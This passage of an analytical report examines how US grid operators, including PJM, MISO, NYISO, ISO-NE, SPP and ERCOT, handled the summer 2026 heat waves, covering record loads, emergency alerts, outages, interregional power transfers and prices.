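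Heat probably tightened the bottleneck. On the morning of July 3, PJM limited one line between Morrisville and Loudoun in Northern Virginia to 3,005 megavolt-amperes. By mid-afternoon the limit was 2,817, about 6 percent lower. Such congestion also caused most of the week's surge in wholesale prices, according to analysts and PJM data that McLaughlin cites.

### Gas and coal met most of the rise

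Gas plants supplied far more power than any other source. FactSet puts their output at more than 70 GW during the July 2 evening peak, or over 40 percent of load.

FactSet describes coal generation as flat and attributes most of the increase to gas. But *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026), by the energy policy research group EPRINC, shows midday coal output rising from 14.3 GW a week earlier to 24.2 GW during the heat wave, while gas rose from 43.6 to 55.0 GW. Coal therefore contributed nearly half of their combined increase. Both descriptions can be right. Coal plants take a long time to start and often run steadily once they are on, so owners may have started them as the heat approached and used gas to follow the daily rise and fall in demand.

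EPRINC puts wind and solar output at 7.5 GW in both weeks. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.7 GW implied by PJM's net load figures for 5:55 p.m. on July 2, particularly since solar farms normally produce more at midday than in the early evening. PJM's figure, about 8 percent of measured load, is the better guide to the peak because it refers to that exact time. Wind and solar output may not have grown between the two weeks, but PJM would have had serious trouble meeting demand without it.

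### PJM's assessment and the manufacturers' objection

In his July 9 review for PJM's operating committee, Dajewski listed PJM's successes as serving a record peak, forecasting it well, coordinating well with its members and neighbors, and obtaining both federal orders.

The first problem he listed was that PJM's load forecasts for the following days were too high. He attributed this to errors in the temperature forecast, to the holiday and possibly to saturation, which occurs when nearly every air conditioner is already running at full power and a further rise in temperature adds little load. He also listed the high outage rate, the late net load peak, the emission limits on plants and the way owners notify PJM of those limits. Micek reports that he told the committee PJM had used every available generator on July 2, and that its capacity position remained "an area of concern".

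The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which represents large industrial customers, gives a different account of July 2. In *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026), it calculates that PJM had about 6.5 GW of operating reserves above the requirement in the day's hottest hours, and that reserves were still 55 percent above the requirement at the tightest point. The association asks why customers are paying scarcity prices while new power plants wait for PJM to connect them.

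PJM's log contains no primary reserve warning for July, which is some evidence for the association's view. Across the grid as a whole, PJM was therefore further from blackouts than the list of emergency steps suggests. But the surplus was about as large as the demand response PJM had called, so PJM would have had little or no surplus if those customers had not cut their use. Some of the surplus also could not reach the zones that were short, and PJM logged both the backup generator warning and the order to deploy all resources as measures for transmission security.

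## Early July in the Midwest, New York and New England

The heat wave behind PJM's July 2 peak also tested three neighboring grids. Load on the MISO grid peaked on Tuesday, June 30. Load in New York and New England peaked on the evening of July 2, about an hour after PJM's. None of the three operators had to cut off customers for lack of supply, although thousands of homes lost power for other reasons.

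| | MISO | NYISO | ISO-NE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of peak | June 30, about 5 p.m. | July 2, 6–7 p.m. | July 2, 6–7 p.m. |
| Peak load | About 121 GW | 31.1 GW | 25.8 GW |
| All-time record | 127 GW (2011) | 34.0 GW (2013) | 28.1 GW (2006) |
| Highest alert | Conservative operations | Energy Watch | Abnormal Conditions Alert |

### MISO: a very high peak without an emergency

MISO's *Summer Reliability Forum* (2026), a May presentation to Indiana's utility regulators, forecast below- to near-normal summer temperatures in MISO's northern and central regions and above-average heat only in the south.

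Six weeks later, load reached 121 GW, which Storrow calls the highest in at least a decade, based on federal data going back to 2016. But RTO Insider's *Late August Heat Wave Delivers 122-GW MISO Summer Peak* gives a higher figure for August 2024, and Modo Energy, a power market analysis firm, puts the June 30 peak at 124 GW. Some of these figures may be hourly averages and others momentary readings. If the 122 and 124 GW figures are comparable, the June 30 peak was higher than the 2024 one. In any case, it was 3 to 6 GW below the record.

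Utility Dive reported that MISO declared conservative operations that day. MISO's *Quarterly Update* (2026) for Missouri regulators describes this as a step for a possible reliability problem. MISO can suspend maintenance on plants and lines, but prices follow the normal rules. MISO would still have to go through a maximum generation warning before reaching EEA 1.

Evenings were more difficult. Wind output was weak all week and fell especially far short of forecasts around the evening peak, according to *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an account of the heat wave by the grid data company Grid Status. Solar output was falling at the same hours, and MISO's batteries could deliver only about 1 GW. Coal plants ran at their highest output of the year so far.

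MISO did declare an emergency on July 15, at almost the same load. Energy GPS's *Heat Event Prompts Emergency Alerts* (2026) puts that peak at 120 GW and reports that MISO moved from the first emergency step to the second, which correspond to EEA 1 and EEA 2. Wind was weak again, but this time coal and gas plants also broke down and load exceeded the forecast.

### New York: short of reserves, with a new cable failing

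New York started the summer with little spare power supply. According to Construction Owners' *New York Grid Reliability at Risk Amid Heat Wave, NYISO Warns*, NYISO expected 34,615 MW of supply and peak demand of 31,578 MW. After the required 2,620 MW of reserves, that left 417 MW.

On July 1, NYISO forecast a peak of 32,410 MW for the next day, which would leave it 415 MW short of its reserve requirement with the same supply. On July 2 it issued an Energy Watch. Its head of operations explained two weeks later, in *July 2026 Heatwave*, that NYISO had expected reserves to stay below 2,620 MW for more than an hour (Markham, 2026). In the public notice, NYISO (2026) wrote that the grid was operating normally and had enough resources to meet demand. It ended the watch the same day.

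Load peaked at 31,097 MW, 1,313 MW below the forecast. Markham estimates that demand response cut load by 704 MW in that hour, which could account for about half the difference. Early holiday closures may explain some of the rest. Markham puts the holiday effect at 600 MW on July 3 but gives no figure for July 2. NYISO used demand response statewide from July 1 to 3. On July 4 it did so only in the southeast of the state, including New York City and Long Island.

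Small solar installations, mostly on rooftops, also lowered the load on the grid and moved its peak to later in the day. Markham's figures, in megawatts, allow a comparison with the record day in 2013:

| | July 2, 3–4 p.m. | July 2, 6–7 p.m. | July 19, 2013, 3–4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the grid | 29,577 | 31,097 | 33,955 |
| Small-scale solar | 4,227 | 1,215 | 101 |
| Demand response | 646 | 704 | 773 |
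| Total | 34,450 | 33,016 | 34,829 |

New York's underlying demand on July 2 was highest in midafternoon, when it came within 379 MW of the 2013 figure. Solar panels were covering over 4 GW of that demand. Load on the grid peaked three hours later, when underlying demand had fallen by 1.4 GW and solar output by 3 GW.

Conditions were hardest in the southeast of the state, where breakdowns of plants and lines exceeded NYISO's planning assumptions. One failure was on the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a new 1,250 MW cable that carries hydropower from Quebec to Astoria in Queens. It failed before dawn on July 1 and returned to service at noon on July 2. Grid Status traces the outage to the Quebec side of the border and reports full output by about 3 p.m., a few hours before the peak. The cable's capacity is three times NYISO's preseason margin, so a longer outage would have made the evening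 much more dangerous. The cable failed again on the morning of July 4, after the worst of the heat.

### New England: the tight evening that passed

ISO-NE forecast a July 2 peak of 25,850 MW and issued an Abnormal Conditions Alert the evening before, describing it as a precaution. On the morning of July 2, it expected "exceptionally tight" conditions, according to its *Hot weather updates* (2026). It had enough power for the forecast load and required reserves, but little extra to cover anything unexpected. It was unsure how much it could import, because New York and Quebec were hot too. ISO-NE planned to use all available generation and demand response, and asked residents to use less electricity from 4 to 8 p.m.

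ISO-NE declared no shortage that evening and lifted the alert on the night of July 3. It first put the peak at 25,351 MW, about 500 MW below its forecast, but its later *Monthly wholesale electricity prices and demand in New England, July 2026* (2026) gives 25,832 MW, almost exactly the forecast. ISO-NE also revised the peak for the June 2025 heat wave upward, from 26,024 MW in *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025) to the 26,586 MW it now lists.

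In June 2025, ISO-NE ran short of capacity and declared an EEA 1. Load in the 2026 heat wave was about 750 MW lower, and the region also had new sources of power. Grid Status compared 72 hours of each heat wave and found that New England received about 27 gigawatt-hours more from Quebec in 2026, an average of 375 MW. All of the increase came over the New England Clean Energy Connect, a new line into Maine, while flows on the older lines fell. Strong offshore wind also helped. Oil plants, which the region uses in summer mainly to meet peaks, generated 37 percent less than in the 2025 heat wave.

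New England's July 2026 peak came in an otherwise mild month. Demand in the highest hour was 2 percent higher than in July 2025, but the region used 6.1 percent less electricity over the whole month.

### How neighboring grids help, and why a shared heat wave weakens that help

Grid operators depend on one another because their regions rarely have their worst weather on the same day. When one region is hot and its neighbor is mild, the neighbor can sell it power from plants that would otherwise be idle, so each region needs fewer plants than it would alone. But when both are hot, neither has much power to send over the transmission lines between them.

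When MISO peaked on June 30, PJM's load was almost 19 GW lower than it would be two days later, and New York's was almost 5 GW lower. On July 2, however, PJM, New York and New England all peaked between 5 and 7 p.m. PJM had cut exports to protect its own supply, and it could buy little from others. Goggin (2026), in *MISO Shows Value of Interregional Transmission with Record Imports during Heat Wave*, puts PJM's imports from four neighbors at around 900 MW during the peak hour, about half a percent of its load. Early that afternoon, about 700 MW was flowing from New York to PJM, according to S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand* (2026), even though both grids were under strain and NYISO had issued its Energy Watch.

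Neighboring grids had much more power to share on July 15, when the heat was centered on the middle of the country. MISO's net imports averaged 17,149 MW from 8 to 9 p.m., over 4,300 MW above its previous record. Goggin, of the consultancy Grid Strategies, attributes the imports to milder weather in neighboring regions and argues for more lines between regions. Grid Status points out that PJM and SPP supplied the most, although both were also under stress from heat. PJM had declared an EEA 1 that day, yet Hanson reports that it consistently sent MISO 6 GW. PJM's load was about 9 GW below its July 2 level, which left it room to export despite the heat.

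PJM and New York also share reserves, a much faster form of help. When a large plant fails, several grids each raise output a little, which fills the gap sooner than one could alone. The help ends once the operator that lost the plant has brought up its own reserves. PJM logged five such events from July 1 to July 4:

| Start | Supply lost | PJM's share | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1, 9:41 p.m. | Bowline 1, north of New York City, 524 MW | 71 MW | 32 minutes |
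| July 2, 9:45 p.m. | Oswego, on Lake Ontario, 816 MW | 136 MW | 30 minutes |
| July 2, 11:51 p.m. | Bruce 2, a nuclear unit in Ontario, 900 MW | 133 MW | 30 minutes |
| July 3, 6:32 p.m. | Several imports and generators | 100 MW | 18 minutes |
| July 4, 8:05 a.m. | Direct-current line at Astoria, 1,200 MW | 183 MW | 15 minutes |

The last entry matches the second failure of the Quebec cable, which Markham puts at 8:02 a.m. The log does not record which way the power went, but all the failures it lists were outside PJM, so PJM almost certainly sent the power. PJM's share was 14 to 17 percent of the loss in the four cases where the log lists a size.

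On the evening of July 3, PJM still contributed 100 MW, although it was at EEA 2 and had a backup generator warning in force for the Dominion zone. Grids can keep sharing reserves during a heat wave that affects them all because each holds reserves for sudden failures, and two grids rarely lose a large plant within the same few minutes. But while PJM is helping New York, it has less left to cover a failure of its own. These transfers also cannot supply a neighbor through a long, hot evening. The five transfers together delivered roughly 250 megawatt-hours, about 1 percent of the exports PJM cut during the heat wave.

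### Local outages while the regional grids held

In a regional shortage, lower demand and any extra power the lines can deliver both help, and rotating blackouts can end once demand falls. A local equipment failure can leave people without electricity even when the region has plenty. Because the broken cable, transformer or pole is the only route to their homes, they have to wait until a crew repairs or bypasses it.

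The outages in Michigan and Wisconsin were local. Grid Status links them to severe storms that crossed both states on the evening of July 3. The storms reduced MISO's load by cutting power to homes. Utility Dive cites the forecaster AccuWeather's count of 167,000 outages nationwide on the night of June 30, when there were also thunderstorms.

Heat was the main cause of the outages in New York City. Storrow reports that Con Edison, the city's main electric utility, had to shut off power to 9,800 customers. Markham mentions no order to cut off customers in a review of NYISO's actions, which suggests that these were not the rotating blackouts used as a last resort in a grid emergency.

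The timing also points to local failures. About 1,000 customers were without power in the Riverdale section of the Bronx. Residents there said their electricity had gone out at around 11 a.m. (Galindo, 2026, *5,000 Con Edison customers in the Bronx without power amid heat wave*), at least seven hours before the statewide peak. Thousands of Con Edison customers still had no power at 10:30 p.m., long after the peak. An outage that News 12 covered just before the holiday weekend affected more than 400 customers, and Con Edison told some of them that they might have to wait until 11 p.m. on Saturday. Neighbors ran extension cords between houses to keep refrigerators going.

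In hot weather, one cable failure can lead to others. A group of cables called feeders supplies each neighborhood. Heavy air conditioning use warms them, and the hot ground keeps them from cooling. If one fails, the others have to carry its load and get even hotter. A utility may then cut off some customers or lower the voltage to protect the remaining cables. WABC's *Intense heat knocks out power for thousands across New York City* (2026) reports that Con Edison reduced voltage by 8 percent in an area where crews were making repairs. This reduction was meant to protect local equipment, unlike the one among PJM's emergency steps.

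During an earlier heat wave, in July 1999, feeder failures blacked out Washington Heights in northern Manhattan. Con Edison wrote in its *Statement Concerning July 6th Power Outages* that it could not have solved the problem by importing electricity or shutting off another neighborhood. Its crews had to repair the feeders in Washington Heights, and they worked for 19 hours before they could begin restoring power.

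## Mid-July to early September: later heat waves in the PJM and Southwest Power Pool regions

PJM had two more major heat waves after its July 2 peak, one in mid-July and one at the start of September. In mid-July it stayed at EEA 1, although almost as much generation was out of service as on July 2. The most serious alert of these weeks was in the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), whose new western area reached EEA 3 on July 20.

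### July 14–17: a milder heat wave in PJM

PJM's load peaked at 159,021 MW between 5 and 6 p.m. on Wednesday, July 15, according to Dajewski's *July Hot Weather Operations* (2026). That was about 9 GW below the unrestricted peak of July 2. PJM declared an EEA 1 for July 15 and 16 and issued a low voltage alert. Dajewski lists no call for demand response, and Hanson confirms that PJM did not go to EEA 2.

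Power plants were hardly more reliable than they had been two weeks earlier. Outages reached 17.7 GW, compared with 18.4 GW at the July 2 peak and 12.8 GW in PJM's summer plan. The main difference was milder weather in PJM, where the average temperature, weighted by electricity use, reached 93 degrees instead of 97 because the hottest air lay over the southeastern and western United States.

Within PJM, the heat was also milder in the zones that had caused the most trouble. Chicago reached 96 degrees, hotter than on July 2 or 3, but Richmond got no higher than 93, 5 degrees below its July 3 high. Virginia therefore needed less power from elsewhere, which left more spare capacity on the lines that bring it in. PJM warned utilities 19 times to be ready to cut load if a line or transformer failed, down from 68 times in early July.

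PJM could also have recalled some of the steady 6 GW it was exporting to MISO if more plants had failed, but that would have shifted the shortage to MISO, which was at EEA 2 on July 15.

PJM's margin also depended on 23 generating units, with a combined capacity of 5.47 GW, that exceeded their environmental permit limits under a federal order.

### How wildfire smoke changed both load and solar output

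Smoke from fires in Minnesota and Canada drifted into PJM from the north on July 15 and stayed through July 17. Smoke blocks part of the sunlight, so solar panels produce less and other power plants have to produce more. But the ground and the air also warm up less, so people use less air conditioning.

Hanson reports that PJM's solar farms produced less where the smoke was thick, and that cooling load fell in the Mid-Atlantic. Temperatures were 2 to 7 degrees lower than PJM had forecast the day before, which Dajewski attributes largely to the smoke.

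Smoke lowers both solar output and load, and the balance between the two effects changes over the day. If smoke cuts solar output by 2 GW and load by 5 GW at 5 p.m., other plants have to supply 3 GW less than on a clear day. At 9 p.m. there is no solar output to lose, but the air is still cooler. If load is then 4 GW lower, other plants have to supply 4 GW less. Smoke therefore probably helped PJM most after sunset, the time of day when its net load had peaked on July 2.

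July 15 was still the hottest day, so the smoke does little to explain why it was manageable. The smoke did more to end the heat wave early. It also made PJM's forecasts of load and solar output less reliable, which Dajewski puts first among the week's challenges. PJM decides a day ahead which plants to start. If its forecast misses the cooling from smoke, it starts more plants than it needs, which costs money. It can run short of power if the forecast misses the loss of solar output and the air stays hot.

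### July 20: an EEA 3 in SPP's western area

SPP balances supply and demand in two separate areas. The East covers the Plains and belongs to the same synchronized grid as PJM and MISO. SPP added the West earlier in 2026, when utilities in Colorado, Utah, Arizona and neighboring states joined. The West belongs to the western grid, and power can pass between the two areas only through a few converter stations, so the East can send little power when the West runs short.

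SPP put the West under conservative operations, a precautionary step below the emergency levels, at 11 a.m. Central time on July 20. Montalbano (2026), in *Southwest Power Pool narrowly avoids blackouts*, describes what followed:

| Central time | Alert level in SPP West |
|---|---|
| 4:38 p.m. | EEA 1 |
| 5:07 p.m. | EEA 3 |
| By 6:00 p.m. | EEA 2 |
| By 6:50 p.m. | EEA 1 |
| Toward 10 p.m. | Conservative operations |

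The last three times are probably also Central. Montalbano gives them as Eastern, but then the EEA 3 would have ended before it began. If they are Central, the EEA 3 lasted less than an hour.

SPP reached EEA 3, the highest level, 29 minutes after the first alert. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026) notes that the reliability standard allows an operator to skip levels but requires it to use all available plants and demand response before requesting an EEA 3.

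The first reports made the emergency look much larger than it was. McLaughlin (2026), in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, wrote that the warning came from the operator for 14 central states, whose territory runs from North Dakota to Louisiana. FOX 4 later corrected the same number in its own story, *Regional electric grid operator warns electric partners in five western US states*. The alert covered only Wyoming, Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico, and SPP did not order rolling blackouts there.

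McLaughlin reported that several power plants had unexpectedly tripped offline. Montalbano, citing RTO Insider, mentions a 250 MW coal plant that failed as solar output was falling and demand was peaking. A loss of that size would matter little in PJM, but the West is a much smaller system. For comparison, 250 MW is about a quarter of the highest load ever recorded in Colorado Springs, which was 1,034 MW according to Colorado Springs Utilities' *Utilities Board Working Committee Agenda* (2026).

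The Platte River Power Authority, which asked customers in Fort Collins and three nearby towns to save electricity until 9 p.m., attributed the alert to widespread heat, more plant outages, and low wind and solar output. Montalbano, who writes for a Colorado think tank, mostly blames wind and solar power, though the evidence is more mixed. At 5:07 p.m. Central it was just after 4 p.m. in Colorado, hours before sunset, so the usual evening decline in solar power was not the problem, and clouds or smoke are likelier causes of any sharp drop.

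Colorado Springs Utilities points to a weakness in the rules, which do not require utilities in the West to show until summer 2027 that they have enough generating capacity for their own customers. It told its board that some are "significantly leaning into the market" until then, meaning they count on buying power from others. That is cheap while others have power to sell, but in a heat wave across the whole area many utilities need to buy at the same time. The utility expected SPP to publish a full incident report in September.

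### July 27: a record in SPP's eastern area

SPP kept the West under conservative operations for the rest of the week. It may also have declared a second emergency there, since Micek (2026) reports that SPP ended an EEA 2 in the West on July 24. That cannot be the July 20 alert, because SPP described conditions in the West as stable in a July 22 notice, relayed in NMPP Energy's *SPP is Extending Conservative Operations Advisory for the West BA Area* (2026). But the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026) goes through SPP's advisories for that week and mentions no new alert.

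By then, heat was building in the East. The population-weighted average temperature across SPP, including day and night, was 89 degrees on July 27, the highest since August 2023. Load in the East peaked at 58,127 MW at 4:47 p.m., according to S&P Global's *SPP sets all-time peakload record of 58.127 GW* (2026).

The size of the increase over the old record is less certain. S&P Global puts it at 369 MW, which implies an old record of 57,758 MW, but Micek gives the old record, from August 21, 2023, as 56,184 MW. Micek also found a reading of 56,553 MW in SPP's data for July 27, which is exactly 369 MW above the 2023 record. S&P Global therefore seems to have combined numbers from two different measures of load. If 58,127 MW is comparable with the 2023 figure, the increase was 1,943 MW.

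SPP spokesperson Seth Blomeley said there were no significant problems at the peak. An S&P Global analyst credited new solar farms, which supplied more than 2.1 GW at that hour, up from 130 MW during the 2023 record. That is under 4 percent of load, but slightly more than the whole increase in demand, even on the larger estimate.

Prices the next day show how unevenly SPP's power was spread. At about 4:20 p.m. on July 28, a megawatt-hour cost over $550 at the East's northern trading hub and nearly $140 at its southern one. In the West, the price was about minus $56, so sellers were paying to get rid of power. The West had a surplus eight days after its emergency, but the lines could not carry enough of it to where it was needed.

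### Why SPP asked for permission to move data centers

SPP obtained its first federal order on July 20. Among other things, it allowed SPP to order data centers and other large users to switch to their own generators as a last resort. The order took effect at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time, about five hours after the EEA 3 had ended, so SPP did not have that option during its worst hour of the month.

The second order came on July 26, the day before the record, and covered both areas through August 3. SPP expected high load, low wind output and more plant outages, and it described the backup generators as "another tool" for reducing risk. A data center that switches to its own generators frees up grid power for other customers, whatever caused the shortage, so the request is weak evidence that data centers caused SPP's problems. *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid's data center challenges* (Storrow,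 2026) describes data centers as a small but growing part of SPP's consumption.

Both areas were below EEA 1 when the second order took effect. The East was only under a resource advisory, which SPP issues when it expects severe weather, many outages or uncertain forecasts, according to its *Current Grid Conditions* page. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Across 17 States Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) nevertheless referred to "the region's energy emergency". On July 27, Blomeley said that no plant had run under the new order and that SPP was still working out which ones could. Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* reports that SPP had not moved any data centers by then either.

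The same heat reached MISO, which forecast a load of 125.5 GW for July 27, less than 2 GW below its all-time record. It had hot weather alerts in effect in all three of its regions.

### August: precautions in PJM and SPP

August was calmer. Through August 28, PJM logged four hot weather alerts but no EEA. It issued 26 warnings about possible line or transformer failures in those four weeks, fewer than on July 2 alone.

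SPP extended conservative operations in the West until August 6, according to the American Public Power Association. When hot weather returned on August 24, SPP issued resource advisories for both its East and West areas, as NMPP Energy's *SPP Declares Resource Advisory for the East BAA area* (2026) shows. The western advisory was due to end on August 28.

### September 1–8: lower load in PJM, but power in the wrong place

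The last major heat wave began at the end of August. PJM's *Hot Weather Alert Issued for Aug. 31 Through Sept. 2* (2026) covered the whole region and forecast temperatures above 90 degrees. PJM then declared an EEA 1 for September 1. In a letter that day, Bryson asked the Energy Secretary for an order lasting through September 8. The order would let plants exceed their permit limits and let PJM move large users onto backup generators.

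Bryson forecast a load of about 152 GW or more and outages of around 15 GW. Setting those figures against PJM's 180.2 GW of capacity gives a larger margin than in any of its earlier emergencies of the season:

| | May 18 (forecast) | July 2 | July 15 | September 1 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load before demand response | 134.0 GW | 168.2 GW | 159.0 GW | 152 GW |
| Out of service | 40.4 GW | 18.4 GW | Up to 17.7 GW | 15 GW |
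| Left over | 5.8 GW | −6.3 GW | 3.5 GW | 13.2 GW |
| Highest alert level | EEA 1 | EEA 2 | EEA 1 | EEA 1 |

The table leaves out trade with neighboring grids, even though exports were one of PJM's main concerns in September. Regions to the south and west were hot, and PJM had firm commitments to send them power. Bryson called these exports substantial but gave no figure. If they matched the 6 GW that went to MISO in July, the margin would shrink to about 7 GW.

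The other concern was transmission. The northern part of PJM had already cooled, which lowered total load but made the grid harder to run. Northern plants had spare power that customers farther south still needed, so more power had to flow south, and some lines reached their limits. PJM could therefore have a surplus overall and still run short in the Baltimore, Washington and Virginia zones, as it had in May.

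Bryson wrote that PJM was considering calling on demand response in those three zones or requesting transmission loading relief, a procedure for cutting power sales between grids when they overload a particular line. PJM also thought it might have to recall exports later in the week.

The Energy Department granted the backup generation authority late on September 1, and PJM had another maximum generation alert in force the next morning. Insurance Journal's *Blackout Risk Rises as Heat Wave Stresses Largest US Electric Grids* (2026) reported that the department had warned of a heightened risk of blackouts in PJM. The department said it aimed to "mitigate the risk of blackouts", but it had used the same phrase for both SPP orders in July, including one issued when neither area was at EEA 1. The phrase is therefore a poor guide to how close PJM was to cutting off customers. Bryson's letter,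 which is more informative, describes a risk that depended on further plant or line failures.

MISO was also under strain. It forecast a load of about 121 GW for September 2, roughly what it had served on June 30, and held more reserves than usual. In the Missouri Ozarks, the Howell-Oregon Electric Cooperative asked its customers to unplug idle chargers and consider raising their thermostats.

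## Texas: a record of 91,308 MW without an emergency

Load on the Texas grid broke the state's record on two consecutive days in July, and ERCOT neither declared an emergency nor asked customers to save electricity. The old record was 85,508 MW, from August 10, 2023. *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026) puts the peak on Tuesday, July 21, at 87,403 MW, while *Another Record Bites the Dust* (Grid Status, 2026) puts it at 87,533 MW. On Wednesday, load passed Tuesday's peak shortly after noon. It kept climbing for about five hours, well above ERCOT's forecast, and reached 91,308 MW.

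Dallas-Fort Worth reached 106 degrees on both days, and Austin reached 104 on Wednesday. S&P Global's *Triple-digit high temperatures boost Texas power grid to new peakload records* (2026) gives a population-weighted average of 91.5 degrees across ERCOT on July 22, about 2 degrees below the record from July 2022. Heat alone therefore cannot explain the new peak. The analysts S&P Global interviewed also pointed to data centers, oil and gas production and population growth.

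### Three figures for the same peak

Published accounts give three different values for the July 22 record, all for the hour between 5 and 6 p.m. Central time.

| Figure | What it most likely measures | Increase over 85,508 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 91,308 MW | Highest momentary reading | 5,800 MW (6.8 percent) |
| 91,134 MW | Hourly average from preliminary billing data | 5,626 MW (6.6 percent) |
| 91,089 MW | Hourly average from real-time data | 5,581 MW (6.5 percent) |

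The middle figure, 91,134 MW, comes from the monthly overview that ERCOT (2026) published on August 17. The same page gives an increase of 5,581 MW over the old record, which matches 91,089 MW exactly but not 91,134 MW. ERCOT therefore probably had both hourly values by then, so the lower one is probably not a later correction. *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026) used 91.089 GW as the current record the next day. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (Mey, 2026), from the US Energy Information Administration, gives 91.1 GW, which fits either hourly value.

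ERCOT compares the 2023 record with its hourly values, so the best estimate of the increase is about 5.6 GW.

In August 2024, the Banner Press reported a new ERCOT record of 85,559 MW. ERCOT (2025) later gave that peak as 85,245 MW, which is below the 2023 record. A revision of the same size, 314 MW, would still leave the 2026 peak as the record.

A change in how ERCOT counts load matters more. Since December 5, 2025, its published load has excluded the power that batteries draw while charging. Grid Status calculates that demand was higher on July 30 than on July 22 if charging is included. Batteries return most of that power to the grid a few hours later, so excluding it gives a better measure of what Texans consumed, but power plants still had to produce it at the time.

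### Why the afternoon was easy

Gas plants met 48 percent of load in the peak hour and solar farms 32 percent, according to Mey. Solar accounts for most of the difference from 2023:

| | August 10, 2023 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load, hourly | 85.5 GW | 91.1 GW |
| Solar output in that hour | Nearly 10 GW | Nearly 29 GW |
| Left for other sources | About 76 GW | About 62 GW |
| Real-time price per megawatt-hour | Nearly $2,400 | Under $30 |

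Load had grown by 5.6 GW in three years, but solar output at the peak had grown by about 19 GW, so all the other sources together had to supply roughly 13 GW less than at the 2023 peak.

Texas had so much power during the record peak that its batteries were still charging. Battery owners make money by buying power when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, so charging at that time means that they expected higher prices later. Cobler reports that at around 5 p.m., ERCOT had more than 20 GW of committed generating capacity beyond what customers were using.

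That 20 GW is a broader measure than the one ERCOT uses to decide on emergency steps. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) explains that ERCOT tracks the capacity that can respond immediately when a power plant fails. If that capacity drops below 3,000 MW, ERCOT can issue a watch and call on customers contracted to cut their use.

ERCOT issued no such watch in July. Its overview lists only two notices for the month, neither about heat. One was an advisory on July 4 about a geomagnetic disturbance, a solar storm that can induce currents in power lines. The other was a watch on July 9, after one of ERCOT's hourly plant-scheduling runs failed to finish on time.

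In July, ERCOT did intervene in a less visible way by ordering 22 generating units to run for a total of 422 hours that their owners had not planned. It ordered 89 percent of those hours to secure enough capacity and the rest to relieve overloaded lines. The total was slightly lower than in June, so the record load did not lead to an unusual number of these orders.

Some Texans lost power on July 22 for a local reason. Thunderstorms hit Houston that afternoon and evening and cut off about 11,000 customers.

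### Prices on the record day

The real-time price at the peak was much lower than during earlier demand records. S&P Global's figure of nearly $2,400 for 2023 is for the North hub, the most heavily traded pricing point in Texas. IEEFA's *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low* (2026) gives $4,477 for the same hour, perhaps because it uses the highest price in the hour while S&P Global uses an average. On August 20, 2024, when load was about 6 GW lower than on July 22, the real-time price reached the market's $5,000 cap.

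Day-ahead prices for July 22 averaged $76 during the daytime and early evening, only slightly above the five-year average for the date. The highest real-time price of the day was $378, at around 10 p.m.

Cheap natural gas also kept power prices down. It cost about $2.50 per million British thermal units at the Houston Ship Channel, roughly $1.10 less than the five-year average for the date. But fuel cannot explain the gap between $30 and $2,400. Power prices reach the thousands when a grid is running short of plants, and Texas had plenty of them on July 22.

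A broker quoted by S&P Global gave two more reasons. ERCOT had scheduled plant maintenance so that fewer units were offline in summer. In December, it had also introduced a market system that calculates the cheapest mix of energy and reserves every few minutes, so batteries no longer had to hold back as much power for reserves.

### The evening of July 22

The grid was under more strain after sunset. Wind was very weak, and net load reached 75,733 MW at around 8 p.m. That was 7.3 GW above the previous record, set on a cold morning in February 2025.

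Batteries had been charging at 5 p.m., but by 8 p.m. they were supplying 11.4 GW, according to IEEFA, more than the state's coal or nuclear plants. That left about 64 GW for gas, coal, nuclear and smaller sources. Battery output peaked at 11,980 MW that evening, a record at the time and about 8 GW more than on the evening of the August 2024 peak.

Most batteries in Texas can run at full output for only one or two hours. As they ran down, more expensive plants had to replace them, so the price peaked at 10 p.m., about four hours after load did. Spare capacity was probably also much smaller by then, because the 20 GW that Cobler reports was available while solar farms were still producing nearly 29 GW.

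### Why large users switch off at 5 p.m.

Many large electricity users in Texas cut their use on hot afternoons to pay less for transmission lines, even when power is cheap and ERCOT has not asked them to cut back.

After each summer, ERCOT identifies the 15 minutes of highest load in each month from June through September. A large user's average demand over those four intervals determines its transmission charges for the following year. The industry calls this method 4CP, short for four coincident peaks. TheEnergyMag's *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT* (2026) cites an estimate that these charges come to about $50,000 a year per megawatt.

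At that rate, a 100 MW site that runs through all four 15-minute intervals would pay about $5 million. If it switched off for three of them, its average would fall to 25 MW and it would pay about $1.25 million, a saving of about $1.25 million for each interval avoided.

Users learn only afterward which interval counted, so they have to guess. In 2025, all four intervals fell on weekdays at 5 or 5:30 p.m., but each month had several hot afternoons with almost the same load. Enverus' *Precision Power Forecasting* (2026) describes one of the services that sell predictions. Enverus issued nine peak-day alerts in July 2026, and one was right.

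Bitcoin miners are especially suited to cutting their power use at peak times because their computers can stop at short notice and they lose only the bitcoin they would have produced. Publicly traded miners alone had more than 5.1 GW of power capacity in Texas early in 2026. According to Woodfin's preseason slides, all large users together cut their demand by about 4,300 MW during the 2025 peaks, or 5 percent of that summer's highest load.

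The July interval did fall on July 22, and Enverus had warned its customers the day before. Large users therefore had good reason to switch off, and many probably did. Grid Status writes that early-afternoon demand was high enough to outweigh any such cuts, but does not estimate their size. If users cut as much as in 2025, demand without the cuts would have been about 95 GW.

Forecasts that count on these cuts can be too low. NERC's preseason forecast, which allowed for them, implied a peak near 81 GW, about 10 GW below the actual load on July 22.

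After July 22, large users could reasonably assume that July's peak had passed, so they had less reason to switch off for the rest of the month. Grid Status thinks this helped keep load high the following week, along with continued heat and low prices.

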